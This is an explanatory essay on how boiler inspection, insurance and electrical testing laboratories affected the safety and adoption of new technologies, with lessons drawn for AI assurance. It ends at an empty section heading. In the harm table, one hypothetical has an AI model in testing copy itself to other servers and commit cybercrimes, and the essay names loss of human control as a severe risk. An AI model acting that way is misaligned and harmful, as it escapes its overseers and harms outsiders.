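# When reliability assurance created markets for risky new technologies, and what that implies for AI

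## Why would an outside check make people willing to buy a dangerous technology?

Assurance is evidence, from someone other than the maker, that a product or organisation meets a stated level of safety or reliability. It includes testing, inspection, audit and certification (an outside body's formal statement that something meets a written standard). Engineers and insurers developed these checks for steam boilers in the nineteenth century, and later for electrical equipment, aircraft and nuclear plants. Some advocates of similar checks for artificial intelligence argue that the earlier ones made the machines safer and made the public willing to buy them, lend against them and live next to them. The claim about willingness rests on an economic argument about what a buyer can and cannot see.

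A Lancashire mill owner buying a boiler in the 1860s might not be able to tell from the outside whether it had a cracked plate. Even running it at normal pressure would not make it safe. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, Marten wrote that boilers usually exploded because wear or corrosion had left them too weak to hold even their ordinary load, and seldom because of a sudden surge in pressure. Marten had a stake in that view, since he was chief engineer to a company that sold boiler inspection and insurance. The owner could not count on his staff either. In *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, the historian Bartrip quotes a factory inspector who doubted that one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at. By the count Bartrip uses, boiler explosions killed 710 people in Britain between 1860 and 1869.

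The owner would happily pay extra for the sound boiler, if only he knew which it was.

### How bad products drive out good ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) analyzes what happens to a market full of such buyers. Its example is used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one), but the analysis also applies to boilers.

Suppose half the makers build sound boilers for £100 each and the other half build weak ones for £60. A buyer who could tell them apart would pay £120 for a sound boiler and £70 for a weak one. Buyers can't, so they offer the average, £95. That is less than a sound boiler costs to make, so the makers of sound boilers stop selling. Buyers then realise that only weak boilers are left and cut their offer to £70. Makers of weak boilers still earn £10 on each one, but nobody sells sound boilers, even though each sale of a sound boiler would have left maker and buyer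 £20 better off between them.

Now suppose an engineer whom buyers trust will test any boiler for £8. The maker of a sound boiler pays the fee, shows the certificate and sells at £120, for a profit of £12, so sound boilers return to the market. The maker of a weak boiler has no reason to pay for a test the boiler would fail, and keeps selling at £70.

Akerlof discusses licensing, export inspection and merchants who vouch for quality, but his formal model has no inspector who charges a fee. If we add one, the remedy can still fail. If the fee is above £20, no maker of sound boilers will pay it, however accurate the test. Even with a fee of £8, the inspector may mistakenly pass too many weak boilers. Once he passes more than 16% of them, their makers find it worth paying the fee for a chance at the higher price, and buyers start to value certified boilers less. At about 32%, a certified boiler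 is worth less to the average buyer than the £108 it costs to build and test a sound one, so the makers of sound boilers leave again.

The outcome can be worse when cars come in many grades of quality instead of two. In Akerlof's version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. Buyers value that average car at only three quarters of *p*, so they won't pay *p* for it. This holds at every price, so nobody trades, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

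Real markets tend to survive in a weakened form instead. For *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017) sent undercover shoppers to 129 farm-supply shops in Uganda and had a laboratory test 369 samples of urea fertiliser. On average the samples contained 31% less nitrogen than they should have, and the price barely varied with the nitrogen content. The team also estimated that the hybrid maize seed on sale was less than half authentic. In their field trials, the average return on inputs of this quality was close to zero, while authentic inputs would have returned over 80%. Only about 7% of Ugandan farming households used any fertiliser. This looks a lot like Akerlof's story, except that the market had shrunk without vanishing.

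### Goods that experience does not reveal

Anyone who buys a bad bottle of wine can avoid that label afterwards, which is why economists call wine an experience good. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The term goes back to Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973, and Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists have since used it in two ways. In the first, typified by car repairs and medical treatment, customers can see how things turned out but don't know whether they needed what the expert sold them. In the second, quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, as with organic food. The second sense fits a product whose main defect is a small chance of disaster.

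Suppose that a weak boiler explodes once in 50 years and a sound one once in 1,000, and that the mill owner initially thinks his is equally likely to be either. After ten years without an explosion, the chance that his boiler is weak has fallen only from 50% to about 45%. He has learned almost nothing, because a weak boiler would most likely have lasted ten years too.

Buyers also struggle to learn from failures that are common but ambiguous. A poor harvest might be due to diluted fertiliser or bad rain. Using their trial data, Bold and colleagues calculated that farmers experimenting on small plots would soon notice very heavy dilution, but that most would fail to detect the moderate dilution in fertiliser actually on sale, even after several seasons. Honest sellers gain little if customers can't tell that they are honest. Outsiders who can test or inspect the product can therefore sell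 that service.

### Four things an outside check can do

The inspector in the worked example informs the buyer, and many AI insurance start-ups hope to be paid for doing the same. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that they compete to fill a "trust gap" between young AI vendors and corporate clients who cannot assess an unproven product. Trout works for one of these start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

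A check can also improve the product, either because the inspector orders repairs or because makers change what they build. In the boiler example, a maker who can build either kind earns £12 on a certified sound boiler and £10 on a weak one, so the maker has a small incentive to switch to sound ones. If the fee rose from £8 to £12, the maker would earn only £8 on a sound boiler and would do better building weak ones, even though the test would still be accurate.

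Compensation can also make people willing to buy. Akerlof lists guarantees among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, since they move the risk from buyer to seller. Insurance moves it to a third party. Lior (2023) argues in *Innovating Liability* that insurance helps new technologies spread because early adopters expect prompt payment if something goes wrong, even while courts have not settled who is liable. She supports the argument with historical cases, from textile mills to cars, but does not measure how much insurance increased adoption.

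There is some laboratory evidence that holding sellers liable for quality improves a market more than letting buyers verify it. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people play buyers and expert sellers, with each group playing one of 16 versions of the market. Half the versions had a liability rule that required sellers to supply good enough quality. Half let buyers verify what quality they had received, so some versions had both rules and some had neither. In theory, either rule should have made the market work well, but liability made a large difference and verification very little. The result bears only indirectly on certificates, because buyers could see what they had been given without learning whether it was what they needed. A competent boiler inspector would have told them both.

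Lastly, a check can satisfy someone other than the buyer who could block the purchase, such as a lender, an employer or a neighbour. After the attacks of September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, insurers cut back terrorism cover or stopped selling it. According to Trout, major construction projects then stopped because bank loans often required such cover. The developers needed proof of cover for the bank, though they may have been no more afraid than before.

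An outside check can serve one of these functions without serving the others. An insurance policy may satisfy the bank without making the building safer, and an honest test report does not compensate anyone who is injured.

### Three ways incentives go wrong

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Bartrip reports that it was not unusual for people to put bricks on a boiler's safety valve to raise the pressure, and an owner with full insurance has less reason to stop them. Insurers counter this by leaving part of the loss with the customer, inspecting, charging careless customers more and refusing some claims. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

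Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest parties tend to be the keenest to get insurance or a certificate. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 struggled to buy medical insurance. When an insurer raises the premium, the healthiest customers drop out, so the average customer becomes more expensive to insure and the new premium is also too low. A similar problem arises when the makers of weak boilers seek out a lax inspector.

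A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Suppose a workshop worth £10,000 has a 1% chance each year of doing £100,000 of damage. The expected harm is £1,000 a year, but the workshop can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is £100. A £500 precaution that removed the danger would be worthwhile for the town but not for the workshop. Large companies are in the same position if the possible harm is large enough. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that such a firm has no interest in buying insurance against claims it could never pay, which is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

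### Who is harmed, and how often

So far we have considered only the harm a bad boiler does to its buyer, but it can also hurt other people. In 1870 a witness told a parliamentary committee about a boiler that burst at a bobbin factory next to a school. The explosion buried 25 children who were playing outside and killed eight of them. Nobody at the school had chosen the boiler or had any say in its price.

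Customer harm is harm to the buyer or user of a product, while outsider harm falls on people who neither bought nor used it. Economists distinguish them as product and non-product accidents. The distinction matters because the £50 difference in value between a sound boiler and a weak one in the worked example is what soundness is worth to the mill owner, and it excludes the safety of the children next door. A certificate does not solve this problem, because even an owner who knows exactly what he is buying may decide not to pay for his neighbours' safety.

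Frequency also matters. Insurers can set prices and buyers can learn from the record of small losses that happen every week, but there is no such record for a disaster that may never have happened before. Trout combines the two distinctions, counting a loss as large if it exceeds $100 million. The examples are paraphrased from his.

| | Customer harm | Outsider harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A power tool that lacks a safety feature injures its user. A consumer follows faulty advice from an AI model and suffers a minor harm. | A waste plant regularly leaks small amounts of toxins. An AI model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work. |
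| **Large and rare** | A manufacturing defect causes a fatal plane crash. A coding agent that one firm bought from another puts a bug into a core platform, and systems shut down widely. | A nuclear reactor's core melts down. An AI model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. |

The boxes overlap. A falling airliner can kill people on the ground, and the factory boiler endangered its owner as well as the school. The bottom row also covers a huge range. The severe AI risks people usually have in mind (mass casualties, the collapse of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over a system) would cause losses far above $100 million, and much of the harm would fall on outsiders.

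Trout concludes from the economic literature that insurers can add the least when a product harms its customers, who already put pressure on makers, and potentially the most when it causes large, rare harm to outsiders. Other organisations supported the article, and Trout says his employer did not fund it, but the conclusion favours the industry he works in.

### How to tell whether a check created a market

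Showing that assurance created a market requires evidence that fear was holding buyers back, that they believed the check, and that more of them bought than would have without it. The last is the hardest to show because it requires a comparison with similar buyers who had no check. Many technologies spread after they acquired inspectors, but that alone proves little, since useful technologies spread anyway and inspectors go where the technology is already in use.

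*Restoring Trust* (Michelson, Magomba and Maertens, 2024) reports an experiment that did all of this for urea fertiliser in the Morogoro region of Tanzania. At the start, 77% of farmers doubted the quality of the urea on sale. The researchers randomly divided the region's markets into two groups. In one, working with a well-trusted public university, they used posters, pamphlets and village meetings to tell farmers that urea from the local market had tested well. Average concern about quality fell by 30%. The share of farmers using urea rose by 10 percentage points compared with the other group, mostly because people who had not used it before began to.

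This is a very clean demonstration, but it is not quite Akerlof's case, because the urea had been good all along. In earlier tests, fewer than 1% of samples fell short on nitrogen. Michelson and colleagues cite other laboratory studies in the area that also found good urea, which makes the Ugandan results look less typical. The campaign therefore corrected a mistaken fear rather than bringing honest sellers back to a market that cheats had taken over, and maize yields did not rise significantly. The shops also did not pay for the campaign. Michelson and colleagues note that outside testing often costs more than small retailers are willing or able to spend, which is the same problem as the £20 ceiling.

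Nobody ran a trial like this on boilers, but the limited evidence suggests that fear of explosions did not stop most owners from buying them, though some may have hesitated. The Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* describes a body founded in 1854 whose engineers inspected members' boilers, but British industry had been adding steam power for decades before that. On Bartrip's figures, recorded explosions rose from 13 in the 1820s to 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s (partly because record-keeping improved), and the horsepower of fixed engines kept rising throughout.

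## Did insurers' inspections make steam boilers safer?

Insurers' inspections probably made steam boilers safer, though by less than the raw difference in explosion rates. In the 1860s, British boilers that insurers inspected exploded about a third as often as British boilers in general, but careful owners were the most likely to sign up. The evidence that inspection led anyone to buy a boiler is much weaker.

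### From advice to insurance

The Manchester association began by selling inspection without insurance. Its founder, the engineer William Fairbairn, often gave evidence at inquests after explosions and thought that regular examination could prevent most of them. He spent 1854 recruiting mill owners and launched the association in January 1855. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler, according to Bartrip. An inspector visited regularly and wrote a report, which the member was free to ignore. Fairbairn also wanted the association to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

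The association's committee refused to sell insurance because it thought insured owners would become careless. But many owners saw little point in paying for an inspection when the inspector lost nothing if the boiler then burst. The association sent 635 invitations and started with 271 members. In 1859 its own chief engineer left to help found a company that sold inspection and insurance together. According to the historian Fressoz in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, that company was insuring more than 10,000 boilers by 1865, while the association remained below 2,000.

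Competitors followed, including the National Boiler Insurance Company in 1864. That year the association gave in and promised to pay for damage if a boiler it had inspected exploded. A biography of Fairbairn on the Electric Scotland website puts the limit at £300 a boiler and describes the guarantee mainly as a pledge that the inspections were thorough. Even so, the association had only 2,689 boilers on its books in 1874.

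The idea spread quickly to Connecticut, where a group of businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866. According to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*, the company's own account, they reasoned that insurance would give owners an incentive to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection.

In Germany, a boiler explosion at a Mannheim brewery killed one man and injured four in 1865. The article *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* (2015) attributes it to a shortage of water, excessive pressure and poor maintenance. Local boiler owners responded in January 1866 by founding a society for inspection and insurance. Textile manufacturers in Elberfeld and Barmen founded a similar association in 1872, to which TÜV Rheinland traces its origins. The German associations grew into the testing organisations known as TÜV. One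 of these, TÜV Süd, vouched for a Brazilian dam that collapsed in 2019.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) offer TÜV as a guide for AI and urge companies and governments to create trusted outside assessors before the first disaster, whereas the boiler owners acted only after one. The state was already inspecting boilers by then, but the Mannheim society did so well that the state gave up its own inspections, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*.

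### What the premium paid for

The best description of the bargain is in Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper written for actuaries in about 1916. In Hartford's early days, the owner of a plant with two boilers might insure each boiler for $750 and the machinery and buildings for $2,500, or $4,000 in all. If the boilers ran at 80 pounds of pressure, Hartford charged 1% of that sum, or $40 a year. At higher pressures the rate rose in steps to 1.5%, or $60.

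Inspection was the largest expense. By Fitch's time it took about half of premium income, and the other half had to cover claims, agents' commissions and administration. Inspection's share was larger in Britain. Fressoz reports that the Steam Boiler Insurance Company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 shillings to insure it.

Inspecting boilers made business sense for insurers because owners paid for the inspections. In the 1860s, about 6 in every 10,000 British boilers exploded each year. On a boiler insured for £100, an insurer could therefore expect to pay out just over one shilling a year, even if every explosion cost it the full £100. An inspection costing around 17 shillings could not have paid for itself in avoided claims.

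Bartrip's evidence fits this arithmetic. Owners often insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, because it was a cheap way to get an inspection. With so little to lose, the insurer sometimes didn't bother to inspect. The usual argument for insurance-linked inspection, that the inspector's own money is at risk, hardly applied to such small policies.

Inspectors found many defects in the boilers they examined. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed Hartford's report for February 1869, when its inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of which they called dangerous. They found 22 overloaded safety valves and condemned four boilers as beyond repair. Corrosion had weakened the plates of one boiler so much that the inspector's hammer went through them. Hartford said it accepted a boiler only after the owner had put it in good repair.

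In the ten years to 1915, inspectors found 1,685,920 defects, and Fitch says somewhat more than a tenth were dangerous. In 1915 nearly 40% of the defects were scale or sediment left by the water, and inspectors considered only about one in twenty of those dangerous, compared with 44% of the defective tubes.

We can't tell from these totals how many explosions the inspectors prevented. The 1869 report listed about 8 dangerous defects per 100 boilers, but only about 0.2% of American boilers exploded each year in the 1880s. Unless Hartford's customers had unusually bad boilers, most "dangerous" defects would not have caused an explosion within the year even if nobody had repaired them.

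Records of explosions are a better guide to what inspection could have caught. Marten classified 219 British explosions over about four years. He attributed 95 to faulty construction or repair, 54 to faults that a careful attendant should have prevented, and 62 to faults that only periodic examination would reveal (the other 8 had outside or uncertain causes). Marten, who was an insurer's engineer, thought examination would have detected nearly all the faults in the first three groups. A sceptic could count only the 62, or 28% of the total.

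### How much safer were the insured boilers?

Fressoz estimates that in the 1860s, British boilers that insurers inspected had about 2 explosions a year per 10,000, compared with about 6 for all British boilers. Insurers inspected fewer than a fifth of the country's boilers at the time, so the rate for the rest must have been about 7.

Selection explains part of that gap. A witness told Parliament in 1870 that the firms paying for inspection were the safety-conscious ones, which kept their plant in good order anyway. Insurers also turned away the worst boilers. The chairman of National Boiler testified that his company could not condemn a boiler, only refuse to renew its policy, and that some of the boilers it had dropped stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Explosions of those boilers counted against the uninsured group, so insured boilers would have had the better record even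 if inspection had not made any boiler safer.

National figures partly get around this problem. If insurers had merely sorted good boilers from bad, the national explosion rate would not have changed as they insured more of them. By the 1880s they covered about half of Britain's boilers, and the rate had fallen. On Bartrip's figures, the 1860s averaged about 48 explosions and 71 deaths a year. The years 1878 to 1885 averaged about 41 explosions and 41 deaths, even though Britain had many more boilers by then. Nobody took a proper census of British boilers, but the explosion rate seems to have dropped from about 6 per 10,000 to somewhere between 3.5 and 5.

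That is roughly the fall we would expect if inspection explained the entire gap between insured and uninsured boilers. With half the boilers at a rate of 2 and half at 7, the average would be 4.5. But boilers were also improving for other reasons. Makers began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel from 1865, and in the 1870s they adopted drilled holes and machine riveting. Bartrip also mentions better-educated workers, better medical care (which affects only the number of deaths) and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880, but does not try to estimate how much each contributed.

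Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter. Fressoz gives these rates for 1882 to 1892:

| | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

France had about the same explosion rate as Britain in the 1860s and ended up level with it, although insurers were far less involved there. But France also had inspections. Until 1865, government mining engineers checked the outside of each boiler once a year, whereas British insurers made five visits and inspected the inside on one of them. French owners then began forming associations on the Manchester model, and from 1880 the law required a yearly inspection inside and out.

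The American figures suggest that the presence of an insurer was not enough to make boilers safe. Hartford had been in business for more than fifteen years when this period began, yet American boilers were still exploding about four times as often as British ones. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* gives Hartford's own count for 1880 as 170 explosions, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. Fressoz attributes the high American rate to the company's failure to attract enough customers.

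### Why so many owners stayed outside

Internal inspections were a nuisance for owners, who had to shut the boiler down and lose production. Henry Hiller of National Boiler told Parliament in 1870 that most clients were reluctant to do this, which left the company to choose between cancelling the policy and inspecting only the outside. Marten complained that factories overhauled their engines regularly but left their boilers alone for years, because owners believed a good boiler could explode only if someone forgot to feed it water.

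In America, distance made inspection more expensive in some of the places that needed it most. Fitch points out that an inspector got through fewer boilers in the South and West than in the crowded North, and that small, scattered plants cost more per boiler to visit. Sawmills were often small and scattered, and they maintained their boilers badly. Sawing, planing and woodworking mills had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880.

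I suspect the largest reason was that owners didn't pay for most of the harm.

Injured workers rarely won damages, because the law blocked most claims unless the employer had been personally negligent. One boiler maker told Parliament that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Even the Manchester guarantee covered only damage to the boiler and surrounding property.

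American policies left a similar gap. Until a few years before Fitch wrote, insurers considered roughly $5,000 of cover per boiler the proper average. In 1905 an explosion and fire at Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property, fifty times that sum without counting the deaths. Fitch thought that such catastrophes were as hard to predict as earthquakes and that the best possible inspection was the wisest precaution.

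It is less clear whether competition made inspection worse. By about 1916 thirteen American companies sold boiler insurance, and average premiums had fallen from 1–1.5% of the sum insured to less than 1%, in some cases less than 0.5%. Fitch warned that spending much less on inspection could increase losses by a larger proportion. But customers were also buying much more cover, so a lower percentage did not necessarily mean less money for inspectors. Inspectors found 157,462 defects in 1906 and 178,992 in 1915, which doesn't suggest that they had stopped looking for them. The clearest evidence that insurers skimped on inspection is still the British companies' neglect of small policies. But competition also forced the Manchester association to back its inspections with money.

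### What compulsory rules added

British inspection companies worked hard to keep inspection voluntary. They lobbied against a bill for government inspection in 1869, and a member of the Manchester association's committee chaired the parliamentary inquiry that rejected compulsory inspection in 1871. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required notice of explosions to the Board of Trade, a government department, which could then investigate, but did not require inspections beforehand. Later bills for compulsory inspection failed, largely because the private bodies opposed them. Fressoz dates the first British regulations for industrial boilers to 1902. Bartrip concludes that private inspection almost certainly delayed government action, and that it never brought explosions under control because owners could opt out. Fressoz rates the insurers more highly, but agrees that they still did not cover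 about half of boilers.

American steamboats offer a better test of compulsory inspection because Congress tried it twice. An 1838 law required an inspection every six months. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, boat owners paid them $5 a visit, and the law set no criteria for passing a boiler. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the inspections as often perfunctory or fraudulent, and finds no measurable effect on explosions.

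In 1852 Congress set up a government-funded inspection service. Its inspectors licensed engineers and pilots and could order changes at any time. Every year they had to test each boiler by pumping it full of water to one and a half times its working pressure. Langlois and colleagues used the trend before the law to estimate what would have happened without it. They predicted an average of 6.4 explosions per billion person-miles from 1853 to 1860, but the actual average was 2.4. The actual rate was 77% below the prediction in the first year and 42% below it in the last, since the prediction assumed boats would keep getting safer without the law. Better pumps and water gauges were also spreading around then, so the law may not explain the whole difference.

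The two laws differed in several ways at once, so we can't attribute the improvement solely to who paid the inspector. The water-pressure test may have mattered too, although experts disagreed about it. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without one. Marten had seen old boilers pass at double their working pressure while dangerously corroded, and Hartford complained that official inspectors relied on the test and missed corrosion inside. (Both, of course, sold the alternative.)

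Fitch says that locomotive boilers had an excessively heavy accident record and that most were uninsured. Compulsory federal inspections began in 1912 and reached boilers that insurers had not. *Running Out of Steam* (Aldrich 2007) finds that the inspections sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, though at high cost. The improvement stalled after 1932.

The United States eventually combined public rules with private inspectors for factory boilers. Boiler makers were already pressing for uniform specifications when Meier (1903) put their case for changing the marine rules in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*. In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its rules for building stationary boilers. States could also use insurers' staff as inspectors. Under a bill before the Maine Legislature, an insurer's employee could become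 a certified special inspector by passing the state's examination or holding an equivalent certificate. The state would not pay the inspector's salary or expenses, but the inspector would have to meet its standards to keep the certificate.

### Did inspection widen the use of steam?

Steam power was spreading fast without widespread independent inspection. Insurers estimated that Britain had about 80,000 steam engines in the 1860s and 120,000 in the 1880s. In 1870, more than four-fifths of British boilers had no independent inspection. The United States had about as many boilers as Germany in the 1880s, even though American boilers exploded nine times as often.

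Steamboat travel also grew rapidly before effective inspection. According to Langlois and colleagues' figures, passengers on the western rivers travelled 31 million miles in 1825 and 1,420 million in 1852, before the effective law came in. Traffic more than doubled in the eight years before that law and grew by only 37% in the eight years after it. Many other things affected river traffic, but the figures don't suggest that the law reassured many new passengers. Explosions per mile had already fallen by about nine-tenths since 1825, so gradual improvements in the boats may have reassured people more than any certificate did.

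The best evidence that fear held steam back is in Fairbairn's biography. It says that fear of the boiler limited the use of high-pressure engines, which used less coal. But the remedy it describes is a safer boiler design, with two small fire tubes instead of one large one. Fairbairn patented the design in 1844, a decade before his association was founded, and manufacturers widely adopted it.

France came closer to using assurance to open a market. In 1823, when the country had only a couple of hundred steam engines, the interior minister banned high-pressure ones near homes, which in practice kept them out of cities. Industrialists protested, and the Academy of Sciences worked out a compromise. Each boiler would have a safety valve beyond the workers' reach and metal plates designed to melt before the steam got too hot, and a government engineer would inspect the boiler every year. Fressoz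 argues that such rules made the machines safer and also gave owners a legal right to run them in the city. The rules also protected owners in court, so some neighbours may have put up with the boilers without feeling safe beside them.

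## How did fire insurers come to test electrical equipment, and did that spread its use?

Fire insurers had more to lose from a faulty switch than boiler insurers had from a faulty boiler. Boiler policies were often small and paid nothing to injured workers, but an electrical fire usually starts in the owner's building, which a fire policy covers. Fire insurers were therefore writing wiring rules by 1881, and in 1894 they helped pay for a testing laboratory. Their approval probably helped some early sales of electric light, but electricity was spreading before the laboratory opened, and the evidence doesn't show how much the tests sped it up.

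### Mill owners who insured each other

The approach began in New England's textile mills. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, made his mill less likely to burn and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused, so Allen recruited other careful owners and they insured each other, according to *Our history* by FM, the modern successor to their company. The company was a mutual, owned by the firms it insured. Members of mutuals got money back when losses were low and might have to pay extra in a bad year.

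In *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, Atkinson (1900) describes fifty years of a similar company, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, where he was president. In 1850 it charged from 0.4% of the sum insured for some storehouses to 1.5% for certain mills. Atkinson understood that this was about three quarters of what ordinary insurers charged. Over the next fifty years it never had to ask members for extra money.

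For most of that time, an officer of the company inspected each mill about once a year. After Atkinson took over in 1878, he set up quarterly inspections and cancelled policies on mills he could not bring up to standard. He also sorted the mills into ten classes and compared losses with premiums. Losses were more than 60% of premiums in one class and only 10% in another, so he raised rates and demanded better protection in the classes with high losses.

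From about 1880 he pushed automatic sprinklers, which open when the heat of a fire melts a piece of solder. Two of his fellow insurers firmly opposed them, but he made sprinklers a condition of cover, and within twenty years almost all the mills had them. In 8,942 fires in buildings with sprinklers, the sprinklers put out 65% without help and were practically useless in 5%, according to a chapter by an engineer at another insurer in Zartman's *Fire Insurance* (1909).

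Atkinson's staff also tested what the mills bought. When they found that most mineral lubricating oils gave off dangerous vapour, Atkinson told the makers he would publish a warning. The makers threatened to sue, but a year later he couldn't find any of the bad oil for sale, even for an experiment. The company later issued lists of acceptable hose, pumps and electrical fittings. By 1886 the factory mutuals had their own laboratory, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*.

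Over the fifty years, fires cost the Boston company an average of 16.5 cents a year for every $100 it insured. Atkinson expected full sprinkler protection to cut this to 10 cents or less. As with boilers, selection explains some of the good record, since he judged a mill's managers as carefully as its buildings and turned bad managers away. Selection less easily explains the improvement he reports in paper mills. They had been burning far more than other mills, and instead of dropping them the company raised their rates and got the owners to rebuild. In the following ten years it had no paper mill loss above $5,000.

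Fire insurers also spent a much smaller share of their premiums on inspection than boiler insurers, who spent about half. Zartman puts the cost of a large fire inspection bureau at 4 to 5% of the premiums on the properties it visited. An insurer could plausibly save that much by preventing fires, although according to the chapter nobody could tell what would happen if inspections stopped.

### Early wiring and the Chicago fair

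The mills' first electric lights were arc lamps, in which current jumps between two carbon rods. Atkinson recalls that the wires were bare, sometimes with one directly above another, and that fires were very frequent in the first year, though none was very costly. Thomas Edison sold a system that used incandescent bulbs instead. In May 1881 he assured New York's fire insurers that it was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* quotes his letter and notes that New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year.

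In October 1881 the insurers, through the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, adopted a short set of rules for electric lighting rather than take his word for it. For example, wires had to have two coats of approved insulation and 50% more conductivity than the lights needed.

Rules for installers did not cover which switches or cables were safe to install. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected buildings for Boston's fire insurers, wanted to test equipment before it went on sale, but his employers turned the idea down. He got another chance at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. The fair's Palace of Electricity had a mass of new wiring beside a flammable shell of plaster and jute. The insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, and sent for Merrill to inspect the wiring. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the laboratory's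 authorised history, credits his inspections with at least part of their decision to insure the fair. The fair's builders had also strengthened its fire brigade and water supply.

Merrill opened his laboratory in Chicago the following year, above a fire patrol station. UL Research Institutes' *129 Years* puts the value of his first equipment at $350. In March 1894 he signed his first report, on asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof insulation. He found that it was fireproof but did not insulate. The laboratory took the name Underwriters Laboratories (UL) when it received its charter in 1901.

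Meanwhile, the wiring rules had multiplied. PASS National counts more than five nationally recognised electrical standards by the end of the century, which caused serious problems for manufacturers as well as insurers. In March 1896, 23 people met in New York to agree on a single standard. Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* lists telegraph companies, street railways and architects among the groups represented, and Merrill attended for the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the fire insurers' trade association. The group sent a draft to more than 1,200 people in America and Europe, and it became the National Electrical Code of 1897. Electrical and architectural bodies had helped to write the code, but its title page presented it as the "rules and requirements" of the National Board of Fire Underwriters.

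### What a manufacturer had to do

A manufacturer who wanted UL's approval sent in a description of the product, and UL replied with the number and sizes of samples it needed. Testing took from ten days to six months, and the average in 1916 was one month. Engineers tried to reproduce the worst conditions the product might meet. Zartman describes how they tested a fire door. They built it into one wall of a gas furnace, which they heated to about 1,000°F in the first five minutes and eventually to between 1,800°F and 2,000°F. After an hour they slid the door out into the yard and turned a fire hose on it.

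About half of the products passed. UL refused to consult for the makers of the rest, who could instead read the standard, fix the fault and pay for another test. Panels of outside experts, many of them insurers, reviewed the engineers' findings. UL then sent favourable results to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins.

A good sample does not prove that later units will be as good, so UL also checked later production. For some products, it repeated the tests at least once a year. From 1906 it offered a stricter service, in which an inspector went to the factory, worked through a checklist on the first batch and returned for further checks. Goods made under this service could carry a UL label. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* traces the label partly to that fire, after which Merrill saw how easily people could sell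 fire equipment that didn't work. By the early 1920s UL had inspectors in 68 cities and was issuing 50 million labels a month.

### Who paid for the laboratory

Fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers backed Merrill with small sums in 1894. In 1895 the laboratory completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. The National Board soon began contributing, and later gave more towards a new building. But UL's 1901 charter already allowed it to make contracts with manufacturers about recommending their products to insurers. By 1909, according to Zartman, the insurers maintained the laboratory and applicants' fees covered part of the cost of testing. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board's, and from then on it relied on fees that manufacturers owed whether or not their products passed.

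There is some disagreement about how much the insurers gave. Crawford and Goh (2025), in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*, write that the National Board funded UL at a large annual cost, and that UL's yearly budget had reached $300,000 by 1916. Merrill objected to similar statements at the time. He wrote that the National Board's press notices about large annual contributions would "not bear analysis" beside the published accounts. He did credit the insurers with having contributed a quarter of a million dollars, apparently in total. If so, everything they had given since the 1890s came to less than one year's budget, and manufacturers were probably paying most of the running costs well before 1917. (Merrill wanted UL to look independent of the insurers, so he had a reason to play down their share.)

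The insurers had their own reasons for distancing themselves from UL. An officer of the National Board worried that the Board would be drawn into lawsuits over UL's decisions, and mentioned disputes about wire, hose and acetylene equipment.

This history is encouraging for AI testing because a few insurers could start a laboratory cheaply. The income that followed would be harder to copy. Manufacturers paid UL because its approval affected whether they could sell their goods, in large part because of insurers.

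### How a voluntary mark became hard to do without

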